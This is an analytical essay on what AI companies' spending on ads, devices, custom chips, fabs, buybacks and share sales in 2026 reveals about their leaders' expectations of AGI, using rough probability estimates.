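The Information reported that OpenAI told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.4 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $102 billion in 2030. Sales have grown quickly but are behind that plan. Ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August 31, less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Finance chief Sarah Friar said the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even if the annual rate had been $1 billion from launch through August, $2 billion from September through November and $3 billion throughout December, ad revenue for 2026 would be only about $1.3 billion.

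The 2030 target looks much harder. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. At $25, OpenAI would have to show about four trillion ads a year to earn $102 billion. That is 11 a day for each of ChatGPT's one billion weekly users, including those who pay to avoid ads. Higher prices would help, but some advertising agencies complained in August that the ads weren't performing (*ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, MediaPost, 2026).

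### Shopping, video and a speaker

OpenAI's first attempt at selling goods inside ChatGPT failed. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and planned to add more than a million merchants from the e-commerce platform Shopify (Fortune (2025)). By March 2026 only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through any AI tool, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through the feature. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu (2026)) reports that shoppers were roughly a third as likely to complete a purchase there as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site.

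OpenAI dropped the feature that month and focused on helping people find products. It returned to purchasing in November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents buy things for some American subscribers, who approve each purchase with a biometric check (International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026)). A shopping agent is closer than a checkout button to AI that does people's work for them, so a lab could build one whatever its leaders thought about AGI.

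OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, six months after launching it. The company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of computing power it needed elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Disney had agreed to license characters to Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, but the two companies wound down that partnership.

The closure of Sora should barely change an outsider's estimate of how soon OpenAI expects AGI. By Hassabis's argument, a lab that expected AGI soon should close Sora, but any lab short of chips would be tempted to close an expensive app that earned little. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the resources for more profitable work. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, similarly describes a company desperate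 to lose less money.

OpenAI is still developing its hardware device. It announced in 2025 that it would buy io, a startup founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. The first product is a screenless smart speaker that will cost more than $300, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) reports that the launch is planned for early 2027, with a smart lamp and possibly glasses to follow.

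### How badly OpenAI needs the money

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

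At $3 billion a year, ads would cover 6 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, before the cost of running the ad business. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at the current rate of spending, and $3 billion a year from ads would add about ten weeks. If that rate doubled every year, the money would run out in early 2028. OpenAI's leaders may therefore want ads for what they could earn by then. The $11 billion in ad revenue forecast for 2027 would pay for more than a fifth of a compute budget the size of 2026's.

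If researchers can use that compute, ads might bring AGI closer, which weakens the five-day calculation. The calculation also assumes that the people who build ad systems would otherwise speed up AI research. Some might, since OpenAI's ad system uses a custom language model that works out what a user wants and runs the ad auctions, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). But an experienced ad salesperson has little to offer a research team. Fidji Simo, who wrote the January announcement, previously ran the Facebook app and the grocery delivery company Instacart, which both sell advertising.

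OpenAI also has reasons to want ads regardless of how much cash it has. Ads help pay for the free tier, which brings in people who may subscribe later. They also give investors another source of revenue to value before OpenAI's planned 2027 IPO. And they would be useful insurance for an executive who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2029, because the lab would still need revenue if AGI didn't arrive.

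The labs that declined ads had other sources of income. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep its Claude assistant free of ads, but it gave up little because it earns most of its revenue from businesses. Hassabis said in January that Google had no plans for ads in Gemini, and he told Axios that his team felt no immediate pressure to decide (*DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, 2026).

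| Company | Position on ads in its assistant, early 2026 | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | When its leaders thought AGI might arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing them | $10 billion | As early as 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic | Ruled them out | $17.0 billion | Even odds of one to three years |
| Google | No plans for them | $63.4 billion from Google Search alone | Five to ten years |

If ads reliably indicated long AGI expectations, Google should be the company running them. But Hassabis's dates are hard to compare with the others because his definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent something like general relativity, as well as physical skills. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable either, since Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Still, OpenAI's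 need for cash and its huge number of free users seem to explain its decision to run ads better than its views on AGI do.

Among labs that are short of cash and have a billion mostly free users, I'd guess that 70 percent of those that expect AGI soon would sell ads, compared with 80 percent of those that expect steady scaling. If so, an outsider who thought there was a 20 percent chance that such a lab's leaders expect AGI soon would lower that estimate to 18 percent after seeing the ads.

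### A revenue forecast for 2030

OpenAI's ad forecast was part of a larger forecast that its total revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $284 billion in 2030. OpenAI is on course to earn roughly $35 billion in 2026, so it would then have to grow by nearly 70 percent a year. This is very ambitious for an ordinary company but looks modest for one that expects AGI by 2028, since $284 billion is only about 0.6 percent of the world's wages.

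Slow diffusion or strong competition could reconcile the forecast with early AGI. If AI did a tenth of the world's paid work in 2030 at a fifth of the price of human labor, the industry's revenue would be $1 trillion. OpenAI would reach $284 billion with a 28 percent share.

What the forecast implies about the leaders' beliefs also depends on whether it is an average across scenarios or a base case. Suppose OpenAI would earn $2 trillion in 2030 if AGI arrived by 2028 and $200 billion otherwise. If $284 billion is the probability-weighted average of the two, its leaders put the probability of AGI by 2028 at less than 5 percent. But if it is what they expect to earn without AGI, they could still think AGI quite likely. Companies usually give investors something closer to a base case, which lenders and shareholders can compare with existing businesses.

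The share of revenue from ads may be more revealing than the total. OpenAI forecasts that ads will grow from about 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 to 36 percent in 2030. Someone who expected AI to take over whole jobs by 2028 would probably expect that share to shrink, because selling work should be worth far more than selling people's attention. The forecast is therefore some evidence that OpenAI doesn't expect AGI soon, though I wouldn't put much weight on it. OpenAI may have stressed advertising because investors already know how profitable it is at Google and Meta.

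Martin Peers asked in The Information how anyone could take a forecast for 2030 seriously, and cited the investor Jim Chanos, who had suggested that OpenAI's projections were "just guesses". OpenAI is already behind its revenue target for the current quarter. It has reason to make its forecasts high because they help it raise money, but cautious investors might not believe forecasts that depended on AGI. For an outsider, the forecast is therefore weaker evidence than a purchase, which costs the company something.

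### Researchers, compute and payback dates

Knowing how many senior researchers and chips OpenAI has moved to its consumer products would be much more informative. Suppose a lab transferred a fifth of its senior research staff to advertising. Perhaps 5 percent of leaders with short expectations would allow this, compared with 20 percent of those expecting steady scaling. The likelihood ratio would be 0.25, so an outsider who had put a 20 percent probability on the lab's leaders having short expectations would lower it to 6 percent.

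Two decisions suggest that ads haven't displaced much research at OpenAI. In December 2025 the company declared a "code red" that directed its resources toward improving ChatGPT, and it announced its ad tests only after months of delay, according to PPC Land. When it closed Sora, it moved the app's research team to simulating the physical world for robotics. Neither decision required a belief in early AGI, since ChatGPT was facing strong competition from Google and robots could be a good business anyway. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute the ad system uses, because published estimates of how labs divide their compute don't separate it from other work for customers.

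Payback dates are easier to estimate. OpenAI can stop selling ads at any time and will probably recover the setup cost within a year or two, so the project makes sense even if AGI arrives in 2028. The speaker would take longer to pay back. If OpenAI makes $100 on each one, it has to sell 65 million to recover the $6.5 billion it agreed to pay for io. At 20 million a year from early 2027, that would take until spring 2030, or longer with development costs included.

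A company that was sure AGI would arrive in 2027 would have little reason to buy a business that pays back in 2030, unless the device would be worth more after AGI. The device might be worth more because people would want a convenient way to talk to a much more capable assistant, and OpenAI would no longer have to reach them through phones that run Apple's or Google's software. The purchase also brought in a design team and cost about 5 percent of what OpenAI now has on its balance sheet. The speaker is therefore better evidence than the ads that OpenAI expects AGI to take a long time, but it is still weak evidence.

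## Custom chips and chip factories

OpenAI's speaker might not pay for itself until 2030. A custom chip can take as long to pay for itself, and a chip factory can take longer. A company that starts either in 2026 must therefore expect to want computing power after 2028, and some lab leaders think AGI may have arrived by then.

### From a design to a working chip

A company that wants its own AI chip first decides what the chip should do well, such as answering chatbot queries cheaply. Engineers turn that goal into a circuit layout and send it to a factory, a step they call tape-out. The factory makes samples and, if they pass testing, starts volume production. Other suppliers then add memory and build the chips into servers. The whole process usually takes two to three years for a company's first chip.

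OpenAI and Broadcom, which helps other firms turn their designs into manufacturable chips, moved faster. OpenAI (2026) says their first chip, Jalapeño, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Samples were running in the lab by June 2026, and OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of the year. Since a factory needs roughly three months to make samples, the design work probably began by mid-2025, about a year and a half before the planned deployment.

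The company also needs factory space. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes more than 90 percent of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). A company that designs its own chip still has to wait for capacity there. TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, and a production line making Jalapeño can't make anyone else's chips. Custom chips therefore add little to the world's supply of computing power, except where they use each wafer (the silicon disc that chips are cut from) more efficiently.

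Increasing the supply of chips requires more factories, called fabs. The time it takes to build a fab depends mostly on how much of the technology already exists.

| Project | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Jalapeño, initial design to tape-out | Nine months |
| Extra TSMC fab in Tainan, using its existing 3-nanometer process | Announced October 2026, production in the first half of 2028 |
| TSMC's next process, A14, including development, new capacity and ramp-up | Five to seven years |
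| Intel's first Ohio fab | First chips originally due in 2025, now 2030 or 2031 |

The Tainan dates come from Zhang's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call. The Ohio dates come from EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the A14 figure in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and added, "There are no shortcuts." In December 2026, someone who expects AGI in 2028 can do little to increase the number of chips in the world by then, and can mostly only compete for the output of fabs that are already running or nearly finished.

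### When a design pays for itself

A design program is a fixed cost that a company recovers through a saving on each chip:

break-even volume = design cost / saving per chip

A $1 billion program that saves $5,000 a chip pays back after 200,000 chips. If the company pays for the design three years before it gets the chips, and its cost of capital is 10 percent a year, it has to recover $1.33 billion, which takes about 266,000 chips. Industry sources told Reuters that designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars (Cherney and Seetharaman, *Anthropic May Build Its Own AI Chips Amid Shortages*), which would halve both volumes.

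These volumes are small for the largest buyers. Tech Digest reports that OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install 10 gigawatts of custom chips. If each chip used 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be four million chips, and saving $5,000 on each would total $20 billion.

Custom chips save money for ordinary reasons. A company that designs its own chip still pays Broadcom and TSMC but avoids Nvidia's profit margin. It can also leave out features it doesn't need, which lowers the electricity bill. If a site's power supply is fixed, a chip that does 20 percent more work per watt adds as much computing as enlarging the site by a fifth. At the $16 billion a year per gigawatt that Anthropic will pay Nscale, that extra computing is worth about $3.2 billion a year at a one-gigawatt site.

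A custom chip can pay for itself without replacing any of Nvidia's. If a company spends $20 billion a year on Nvidia chips and uses a credible alternative to negotiate a 5 percent discount, it saves $1 billion a year. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists capacity, cost and dependence on Nvidia as OpenAI's motives, and any large buyer would share them. Google first used its own AI chips in 2015, when few executives were planning for AGI.

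### A chip that arrives after AGI

Suppose a company starts a $1 billion program in December 2026 that would deliver 200,000 chips a year from 2029 to 2031. Whether the company profits depends on the value of computing power in those years.

| What happens | Chips that matter | Saving per chip | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grows steadily, without AGI | 600,000 | $5,000 | +$2.0 billion |
| AGI arrives in 2028 and compute stays scarce | 600,000 | $15,000 | +$8.0 billion |
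| AGI arrives in 2028 and AI soon designs much better chips | 100,000 | $5,000 | −$0.5 billion |
| AGI arrives in 2028 and the lab that was ahead then has already won | 0 | – | −$1.0 billion |

The saving is larger in the second row because a shortage would raise the price of Nvidia's chips, though TSMC could raise its prices too and take back some of the gain. The intuition that a long chip project reveals a long timeline rests on the last row, which applies to leaders who value computing power only before AGI. But if the second and last rows are the only possibilities, the program is worth starting whenever the chance of continued scarcity is above one in nine.

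The program also diverts little money or talent from the race to AGI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, so another $1 billion would buy it roughly one more week of compute. Skilled chip engineers are scarce, but most of them wouldn't otherwise be training models. Starting a chip program is therefore weak evidence about a lab's expectations. If 85 percent of large labs that expect AGI soon would start one, and 90 percent of those that expect steady scaling, then seeing a lab do so lowers the probability that it expects AGI soon from 20 percent to 19 percent.

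### The programs in late 2026

Google rents out its tensor processing units (TPUs) in its cloud, sells whole systems for customers' own data centers, and supplies a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Converge Digest puts the TPU capacity of Anthropic, the best-known customer, at more than one gigawatt in 2026, with about 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google's sales of TPU systems will grow from 0.3 gigawatts in late 2026 to 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet citing inventory for TPU systems as one cause of its negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

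Selling TPU systems is better evidence of Google's expectations than designing them. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $84 billion in sales for 2027 is about $26 billion a gigawatt, and once a system is sold, the buyer benefits if compute becomes scarce. An executive who thought computing power in 2027 and 2028 would decide who won the race to AGI would hesitate to sell it to Anthropic. If half of the companies with short expectations would make such sales, compared with 70 percent of those expecting steady scaling, an outsider who saw a 20 percent chance that Google has short expectations would lower it to 15 percent. But Google is also short of power and data center space, and selling TPUs to customers who install them in their own buildings avoids that problem.

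According to Wachter and Wachter, Amazon's commitments to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with a total of seven gigawatts of its own Trainium chips begin to ramp up in 2027, when it also plans to launch the fourth generation. Amazon is also installing more than a million Nvidia chips from 2026, so Trainium adds to its Nvidia purchases rather than replacing them.

Microsoft has its own AI chip line, Maia, but may also buy 40 percent of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, The Decoder reports. Meta planned to put a chip called Iris into production in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*.

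Anthropic had no chip team in April 2026, when Reuters reported that it was considering designing a chip. In July, it was talking to Samsung about manufacturing (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*) but hadn't committed to a design. In August, it confirmed that it was hiring engineers to design chips, citing the need for faster and more efficient computing. *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), a Hungarian report that Anthropic hasn't confirmed, describes a first run of about 200,000 chips, with Broadcom handling the design work. At a design cost of $500 million, that run would break even if each chip saved $2,500.

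| Program | Plans and forecasts | Agreements | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 7.4 gigawatts of system sales in 2027–2028 (Morgan Stanley) | About 3.5 gigawatts more for Anthropic from 2027 | In wide use |
| Amazon Trainium | Fourth generation in 2027 | 7 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic | Earlier generations in use |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 10 gigawatts with Broadcom | Microsoft may take 40 percent of the chips | Samples working in June, first deployment planned for late 2026 |
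| Meta Iris | Production from September 2026 | – | – |
| Anthropic | About 200,000 chips (unconfirmed) | None announced | Hiring a design team |

Anthropic's program is a useful test because Amodei has said publicly that he sees even odds of AGI within one to three years of February 2026. A design team that started in 2026 will probably deliver chips in 2028 or 2029, near the end of that period or after it. Anthropic went ahead anyway, perhaps because the program's cost of half a billion dollars is about five days of its compute bill. Liu (2026) argues in *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs* that the chip is meant to make serving customers cheaper, not to match the fastest chips. Using Samsung's factories would also give Anthropic capacity outside TSMC's queue, which helps a lab that is short of compute regardless of when its leaders expect AGI.

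### Terafab

Elon Musk's companies plan to go further and make chips themselves. Terafab, a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla, would produce, package and test chips in one facility about 70 miles from Houston. The project's website predicts that the two companies will need more than one terawatt of computing power, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). That is at least 65 times what Amodei estimated the whole industry was building in 2026. The chips would go into cars, robots and data centers, including some in space.

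Terafab could cost $119 billion in total, but the companies have committed $16.8 billion, or 14 percent of that, for a first phase (TechRadar's *Elon Musk's giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*). Intel has agreed to license its 14A manufacturing process to the project, and Terafab has reportedly begun ordering tools from ASML and other equipment makers, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026).

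Tesla broke ground in April 2026 on a much smaller research fab near Austin, where its staff will practice making chips before the main factory opens. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of 15 months for the building and six more for the equipment, which would put the first experimental wafers in early 2028. ASML may deliver a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto wafers, in mid-2027, before the building is ready for it. A buyer that accepts such an expensive machine before it can use it seems to be in a hurry, but the machines are so hard to get that any newcomer might take the earliest delivery slot.

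The main factory can't produce many chips before 2029, and Intel's experience in Ohio suggests it could take much longer. Terafab would therefore be of little help in a race that ends in 2028. It makes sense for someone who expects enormous demand for chips in the 2030s, either because AGI has arrived and compute is scarce or because Tesla is selling millions of robots. Very few companies that expected ordinary growth would build their own fab, so if SpaceX and Tesla spend the full $119 billion, that will be good evidence that Musk expects extraordinary demand. The $16.8 billion is weaker evidence, since the two companies are together worth more than $3 trillion. Even the full investment would be little evidence of when he expects AGI.

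### What the chipmakers expect

Chipmakers may provide a second source of evidence about the AI boom. A fab's owner bears the loss if customers cancel orders, so it has reason to check whether their enthusiasm is justified.

TSMC began 2026 with a capex budget of $52 billion to $56 billion and raised it in July to $60 billion to $64 billion. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly above 40 percent to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget is still about 35 percent of expected 2026 revenue, up from around 30 percent over the previous three years. TSMC has given no figure for 2027, but analysts expect $75 billion on average, according to Zhang. That would be 21 percent more than in 2026, while the four largest hyperscalers would have to raise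 their spending by about 37 percent to reach $1 trillion.

TSMC has also left the timing of its spending open. In July it promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion, but when an analyst asked about timing, Wei said "the schedule will depend on the market situation". Morningstar suspects TSMC is staying vague in case the AI buildout slows for a while. TSMC's shareholders seem to want restraint too, since the higher capex weighed on investor sentiment in July even though profits beat forecasts (Qasim and Tyagi (2026), in *TSMC postQ*).

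TSMC's growth forecast is more revealing than its budget. In January it expected its revenue from AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI work, to grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high 50s each year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At 57 percent a year, that revenue would rise about fourfold between 2026 and 2029, while Amodei's projection for the industry, which triples each year, would rise 27-fold. TSMC's forecast is in revenue and Amodei's is in gigawatts, and TSMC may have raised its forecast since January, but neither is likely to explain a sevenfold gap. If TSMC's forecast is roughly right, labs won't be able to buy what Amodei described, whatever they believe about AGI.

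That forecast could reflect doubts about demand, or only the limits on what TSMC can build. Its gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter, so each dollar of production cost brought in about $3.10. By the c/r rule, it should add capacity whenever the chance of selling the output is above 32 percent. But a customer TSMC turns away has few other places to go and may come back later. If TSMC recovered half of the lost profit, the threshold would rise to about 49 percent. A company with so little competition can therefore build cautiously even if it thinks demand will probably be high. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

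Caution can also be a mistake. Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). It also paused work on a fab in Arizona for a year because it was worried about demand, and now expects production there by the end of 2028 (The Phoenix Focal, 2026, *Intel Resumes Construction on Fab 62 in Chandler, Targets 2028 Production*).

Equipment and memory suppliers give a less clear signal. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC, which orders years ahead, told investors it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, while newcomers struggle to get a machine. ASML's output therefore seems to match TSMC's plans better than it matches demand from everyone who wants to build a fab. The jump in memory prices by early 2026 shows that memory makers had not built enough capacity. Because factories take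 years to build, the shortage reflects what those companies expected around 2023, not what they expect now.

Chipmakers' plans are also less independent as evidence than they look. Wei says TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and with the cloud companies that buy from them, so its forecasts partly repeat theirs. TSMC's expansion therefore adds little evidence for an outsider who has already counted the hyperscalers' budgets. Its refusal to expand as fast as its customers is more informative, because TSMC has seen their plans and would bear the cost of an empty factory.

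A customer that was sure compute would be scarce in 2030 could take on the chipmaker's risk by agreeing to pay for a new fab whether or not it needed the chips. Alphabet's long-term contracts for future production capacity shift some of this risk to Alphabet, and Terafab would put all of it on SpaceX and Tesla, which would own the factory. An AI lab that agreed to cover TSMC's losses on a new fab would show confidence in demand after 2028, but this would be much weaker evidence about whether the lab expected that demand to come from AGI.

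## Buybacks, dividends and share sales

A company that expects compute to become scarce can fund more of it by cutting buybacks and dividends or by selling new shares. Either choice might reveal what its leaders think AI will be worth.

### How the cash moves

A dividend is a cash payment on every share. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares and cancels them, so each remaining share represents a larger fraction of the business. A share sale raises cash and leaves existing owners with a smaller fraction, which investors call dilution.

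Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares priced at $10. If it pays a $100 dividend, the owner of each share has $1 in cash and a share worth $9. If it spends the $100 on a buyback, 90 shares remain in a company worth $900, so each is still worth $10. If it sells ten new shares at $10, there are 110 shares in a company worth $1,100, and each is still worth $10. None of these transactions makes anyone richer or poorer if the shares are fairly priced.

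Companies can vary buybacks from quarter to quarter, but investors expect dividends to continue. Buybacks also raise earnings per share, because the same profit is divided among fewer shares. Li Ying (2026), in *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*, reports a calculation by the bank ING that Alphabet's buybacks shrank its share count by 9.5 percent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, which added about 2 percent a year to earnings per share, apart from any growth in profit. Managers therefore have a reason to keep buying back shares whatever they think about AGI.

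### When managers think their shares are cheap

Managers who expect AGI profits that investors haven't priced in will think their own shares are a bargain. Let P be the market price of a share, V what the managers think it is worth, and k the value today of everything an extra dollar of compute will earn. A dollar of buybacks gets the remaining owners V/P dollars of value, and a dollar raised by selling shares costs them V/P dollars. If the company can't borrow, the rule is:

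buy back shares if V/P > k; sell shares to buy compute if k > V/P

For example, suppose a share would be worth $100 without AGI and $300 with it. Investors give AGI a 10 percent chance, so the share trades at $120. Managers who give it a 40 percent chance value the share at $180, so the ratio of their valuation to the price (V/P) is 1.5. For managers who agree with investors, V/P is 1. Suppose also that an extra dollar of compute earns back exactly $1 if AGI doesn't arrive.

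| What a dollar of compute earns if AGI arrives | Managers who give AGI 40% | Managers who give AGI 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | Compute is worth $1.40 on average, so they buy back shares | Compute is worth $1.10, so they sell shares and build |
| $3 | Compute is worth $1.80, so they sell shares and build | Compute is worth $1.20, so they sell shares and build |

Managers who expect AGI place a higher value on both compute and their own companies' shares. Unless compute would earn at least $2.25 after AGI, they do better with buybacks, while managers less convinced of AGI build data centers. A buyback could therefore come from managers who have run out of good projects or from managers who think the market badly underrates AI.

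In 1984 the economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf worked out how investors respond to share sales when managers know more about the company than investors do. Managers avoid selling shares they think are undervalued, so investors suspect that shares being sold are not undervalued, and the price falls. This makes selling shares expensive, and some companies will pass up good projects to avoid it. By this argument, managers who expect AGI sooner than investors do should pay for compute with the company's cash first, then borrow, and sell shares last. If investors also expect AGI soon, the share price already reflects it and selling shares costs nothing extra.

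### The end of buybacks

The table uses figures that Li reports from an October 30, 2026 Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The 2025 cash flow and capex are calculated from the growth rate and free cash flow.

| First nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | About $421 billion | $542.9 billion |
| Capex | About $277 billion | $556.9 billion |
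| Free cash flow | $143.5 billion | −$14.0 billion |
| Buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37.0 billion |
| Buybacks and dividends as a share of cash from operations | 27.4% | 9.3% |

The payout share was the lowest in at least 15 years, and capex exceeded cash from operations for the first time in data going back to 2011. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares, after spending a combined $66.5 billion on buybacks a year earlier. Microsoft made nearly all the buybacks that remained.

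The five companies had to find $64.6 billion from savings, borrowing or share sales to cover their payouts and the shortfall in free cash flow. If they had kept buybacks at the 2025 level, they would have needed $132.8 billion. An outsider who already knows the capex figures should therefore expect buybacks to fall. Suppose that 90 percent of companies with a short expectation would stop buybacks under this pressure on cash, compared with 85 percent of those expecting steady scaling. If the outsider had put the probability of a short expectation at 20 percent, seeing buybacks stop would raise it to only 21 percent.

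Differences between the companies also fit the cash explanation better than the AGI one. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow in the summer of 2026, which could explain why it only reduced buybacks while Meta stopped them, without relying on Nadella's 2025 statement that AGI wasn't coming soon or Zuckerberg's talk of superintelligence. Amazon last bought back shares in 2022, before the AI boom, so nothing that happened in 2026 can explain why it stopped.

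Buybacks in earlier years are evidence against the idea that leaders who expect AGI put every spare dollar into compute. Alphabet and Meta spent $66.5 billion on their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, enough to pay for about 1.75 gigawatts of data centers at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. By that October, Zuckerberg was arguing for building early in case superintelligence came soon. Meta may have bought back shares because he thought they were cheap, or because it couldn't get more sites with power.

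Alternatively, the companies may not have foreseen how much they would soon want to spend. Outsiders didn't foresee it. One analyst told Fortune (2024) that the big technology companies could "significantly hike" their dividends over the next three years, despite their heavy investment in AI. If leaders had foreseen the 2026 budgets, they would probably have kept the $66.5 billion, since both companies were soon asking investors for more than that. The 2025 buybacks are therefore better evidence that spending plans grew quickly afterwards than of when anyone expected AGI.

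### Who sold shares, and why

Three hyperscalers announced share sales in 2026. Each included convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend for about three years and then turns into ordinary shares.

| Company | Announced | Planned sales |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | February | $5 billion of convertible preferred stock and up to $20 billion of ordinary shares |
| Alphabet | June | $15 billion of convertible preferred stock, $15 billion of ordinary shares, $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway and up to $40 billion sold gradually |
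| Meta | October | About $12.5 billion of convertible preferred stock, $25 billion of ordinary shares and up to $60 billion of nonvoting shares later |

Oracle was the first hyperscaler to raise money by selling shares, and the money was part of a package to fund $50 billion of capex, according to IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026). The company said it was combining debt and equity to keep "a solid investment-grade balance sheet" (Fortune, 2026). The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had been rising, and an analyst quoted by Barchart thought the sale would calm lenders who feared the company was borrowing too much. The sale is therefore mostly evidence about how much more lenders would let Oracle borrow.

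Alphabet could still borrow easily and had raised more than $85 billion of debt in the previous year. Alphabet (2026) said that customers wanted more AI services than it could supply and that it wanted to fund its investments "in a balanced way". It expected to turn about half of Google Cloud's backlog into revenue within two years, or about $115 billion a year. Such demand is an ordinary reason to build. Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", but someone worried about losing customers to Microsoft could say the same.

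About $30 billion of Alphabet's plan covers taxes on employees' stock pay. When employees receive shares as pay, Alphabet keeps some of them and pays the employees' tax bill in cash, which amounts to a buyback from its own staff. It now plans to sell new shares to replace that cash, so it has given up even this less visible kind of buyback. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* calls this an administrative change and argues that investors should focus on the other $50 billion. But the $30 billion matters just as much for funding data centers, because Alphabet ends the year with that much more cash than under the old method.

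Alphabet's shares opened about 3.5 percent lower the morning after the announcement, according to Diya TV. On a market value of $4.5 trillion, that is roughly $156 billion, nearly twice what the company planned to raise. Myers and Majluf's argument implies a fall, but share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning. Berkshire paid about $350 a share, roughly 6 percent below the closing price on the day of the announcement.

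Meta got better terms, selling its ordinary shares at $625, only 2.7 percent below the last price before the announcement, and investors asked for about five times as many as were available, according to JRJ's *Meta(META.US)250亿美元股票发行获约5倍超额认购 拟总计筹资980亿美元加码AI* (2026). The discount cost existing shareholders about $0.7 billion. But if Meta's managers thought the shares were worth one and a half times the market price, they were selling $37.5 billion of stock for $25 billion. Either they don't think investors underrate Meta by nearly that much, or they expect a very high return on the compute.

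The timing of Meta's sale is slightly better evidence. Banks borrowed existing shares and sold them in October, but Meta may not receive the money until November 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). Meta has therefore fixed a price now for cash it might not need for a year. An executive who expected breakthroughs in 2027 to raise the share price sharply would prefer to wait, while one who feared a slump would want to fix the price. A cautious finance chief might also fix the price because investors were eager to buy.

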